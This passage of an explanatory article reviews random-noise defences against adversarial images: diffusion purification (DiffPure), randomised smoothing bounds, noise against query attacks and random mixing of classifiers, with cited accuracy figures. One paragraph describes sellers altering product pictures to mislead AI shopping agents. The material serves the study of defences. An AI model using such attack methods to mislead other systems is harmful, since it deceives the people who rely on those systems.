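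Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness makes a defence harder to evaluate. With a deterministic classifier, a tester can try every point on a grid covering a small slice of the possible changes to a picture, and check whether a gradient attack finds the same errors. On one defended network, the grid found 95 per cent of the vulnerable pictures that any method found, while a single run of the gradient attack found 63 per cent, because the defence had mainly hidden the errors from gradient attacks.

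### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, a defence that Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses one to clean pictures. It adds enough noise to hide small alterations, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

Lucas and colleagues tested how much DiffPure needs fresh noise. When DiffPure added the same noise to every picture, it classified 67 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83 per cent, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise, at 88 per cent. Their deterministic versions of two other defences were about as robust as the originals. They concluded that the protection came mostly from cleaning the pictures, not from the randomness.

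However, their version of DiffPure fixed only the noise added at the start. The diffusion model can also add a little noise at each cleaning step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested both sources of noise in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. With noisy cleaning steps, an attacker who knew only the starting noise still failed on many pictures, but one who knew all the noise, for example from the seed, defeated most of the defence.

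Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the difference. The table shows how often the defended classifier was right:

| Attacker | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Prepares with one fixed seed, while the classifier uses another | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| Uses one fresh draw per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Averages over several draws per step | 59.3% | 59.0% |
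| Knows all the random numbers | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Averaging works much worse here than against random resizing because the draws have much less in common. The diffusion model can turn one picture into visibly different ones, and Liu and Wei found that its noise affected the result about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. The direction an attacker found by averaging had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best direction for the draw the classifier used. Randomness provides most of the protection here against an attacker who gets one try.

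A fixed seed works as a key if the owner keeps it secret. The table gives an idea of its value on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 77 per cent against an attacker who prepared with the wrong seed and 24 per cent against one who had the right seed. Attackers without the seed could probably push accuracy below 77 per cent by averaging over many guessed seeds, as they would average over fresh noise. With a fixed seed, attackers would gain nothing by resubmitting a picture, but those who query the classifier would again be able to study a function that doesn't change.

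Estimates of DiffPure's robustness have fallen even for attackers who do not know the noise. Its designers reported 70.64 per cent on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) put it at 46.84 per cent and *ADBM* (2024) at 45.83 per cent, both using stronger attacks. Liu and colleagues obtained 48.93 per cent, and raised it to 55.76 per cent by training the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes as well as noise. (The 88 per cent that Lucas and colleagues measured comes from a different attack, so only the comparison within their test is informative.)

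Such evaluations require a lot of computation from researchers, who have to test many pictures. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight GPUs to attack 1,024 ImageNet pictures, or about 1.3 GPU-hours per picture. They suggest that larger pictures also increase the computation an attacker needs, but 1.3 GPU-hours is little for an attacker who needs only one picture. Athalye and colleagues reject defences that only make the attacker compute for longer.

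Random cleaning can also fail by chance. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that a random draw can produce a wrong answer for a picture the system otherwise gets right, so a persistent attacker can keep trying until this happens. The paper describes a limited attack on a diffusion-based defence, starting with 64 pictures that the defence classified correctly. After 100 steps, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1 per cent, or nine pictures.

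Newer designs add more noise. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) strengthens the noise both before and during cleaning, and reports a record 44.23 per cent on ImageNet, about two points above the previous best. Nguyen and Ta tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that Nie and colleagues also used to obtain 70.64 per cent. The result could therefore be lower under attacks designed for this defence, although they state that it does not rely on hiding gradients.

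The same problem now affects AI agents that read web pages as images. A seller could alter a product picture to mislead a shopping agent, and the agent could defend itself by adding random noise to the page before reading it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this defence on 60 pages. Accuracy was 39.6 per cent against an attacker who did not know about the noise and 12.1 per cent against one who did, even though the test used fresh noise. With JPEG compression, which involves no randomness, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent. With so few pages, the difference between the two defences could be due to chance.

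### A guarantee from noisy votes

The best argument for random noise is that its protection can be proved. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published such a proof in 2019 for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. If the picture changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance *r* (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the winning label keeps at least a share

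$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label is safe as long as this share stays above one half, which gives a safe distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the safe distance is 0.64. This holds for any network and any method of attack, but the distance is fairly small. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the usual limit in the tests above, moves it by 1.74. With the same noise, guaranteeing safety at that distance would require 99.98 per cent of noisy copies to get the same label.

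The guarantee applies to the vote over all possible noise, which is fixed for a given network and picture. A real system samples perhaps 100 noisy copies, so a picture with a close vote can get different labels on different tries. Lucas and colleagues found that submitting pictures repeatedly therefore lowered the randomised version's accuracy below that of a version with fixed noise, even with 100 copies.

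However, if the noise is fixed and attackers know it, they can look for a change that fools those particular copies, and the guarantee no longer applies. In the experiments, attackers gained almost nothing from this once the vote used at least five copies. The proof also assumes that the noise has the right distribution, which is why tampering with the random number generator, described in an earlier section, produced false safe distances.

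### Noise against attackers who see only the outputs

The query attacks on keyed classifiers in the last section relied on comparing the reported probabilities before and after a small change to the input. Noise makes these comparisons unreliable. Suppose a change lowers the probability from 0.900 to 0.899, while the defender's noise shifts each answer by about 0.01 in either direction. To make the difference twice its standard error, the attacker has to query each version of the input about 800 times. An attack with 10,000 such comparisons would need 16 million queries.

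Real attacks can reduce the effect of noise by choosing larger changes and tolerating some mistakes. *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* reports that a network with a well-known noise defence kept 53.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 18.1 per cent on ImageNet under the Square attack, one of the strongest attacks that use only queries. The defence also works only if the attacker has no good substitute network on which to calculate gradients directly.

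### When a mix of classifiers beats each of them

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues used game theory to argue that a defender who picks at random from several classifiers can do better than one who always uses the same classifier, even if the attacker knows all the classifiers and the probability of choosing each. Vorobeychik and Li's random switching between spam filters relies on the same idea.

Later work examined when such mixing helps. Take two classifiers, A and B, and a defender who flips a fair coin for every picture. The attacker must settle on one change before the coin lands. Suppose the pictures divide as follows:

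| What the attacker can do | Share of pictures | Success against A | Against B | Against the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool only A | 10% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Fool only B | 14% | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Fool either, but not both with one change | 30% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Fool both with one change | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fool neither | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 64% | 47% |

Choosing by coin toss helps in the third row, where the attacker has to guess which classifier will answer. It does better than either classifier alone whenever the share in that row is larger than the difference between the shares in the first two rows. Here the share is 30 per cent and the difference is 4 percentage points. As with the spam filters, the defender needs classifiers with different weaknesses, which are hard to get if adversarial examples made for one also fool the others.

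A defender with two such classifiers often doesn't need the coin. Suppose the task is only to decide whether a picture contains a stop sign. One deterministic rule reports a sign if either classifier sees one, and another reports a sign only if both do. For every kind of picture in the table, the attacker's success rate averaged over these two rules is the same as against the coin, so at least one of the rules must do as well as the coin over all the pictures. If every picture in the third row contains a stop sign, for example, the first rule gets all of them right, because the attacker can make only one classifier miss the sign at a time.

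The same argument works for any random mix of classifiers with two possible labels. The defender sets a threshold and reports a sign whenever the mix's probability of reporting one is above that threshold. Averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, the attacker succeeds exactly as often as against the mix, so at least one threshold defends at least as well as the mix. Resubmitting a picture does not help the attacker against the resulting rule, whereas an attacker who keeps resubmitting pictures to the coin-flipping defender will eventually succeed on 74 per cent of them.

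In the guessing game, no deterministic rule could do as well as flipping a coin, because the opponent worked out the learner's guess before choosing the right answer. Whether a picture contains a stop sign, however, does not depend on what the classifier does.
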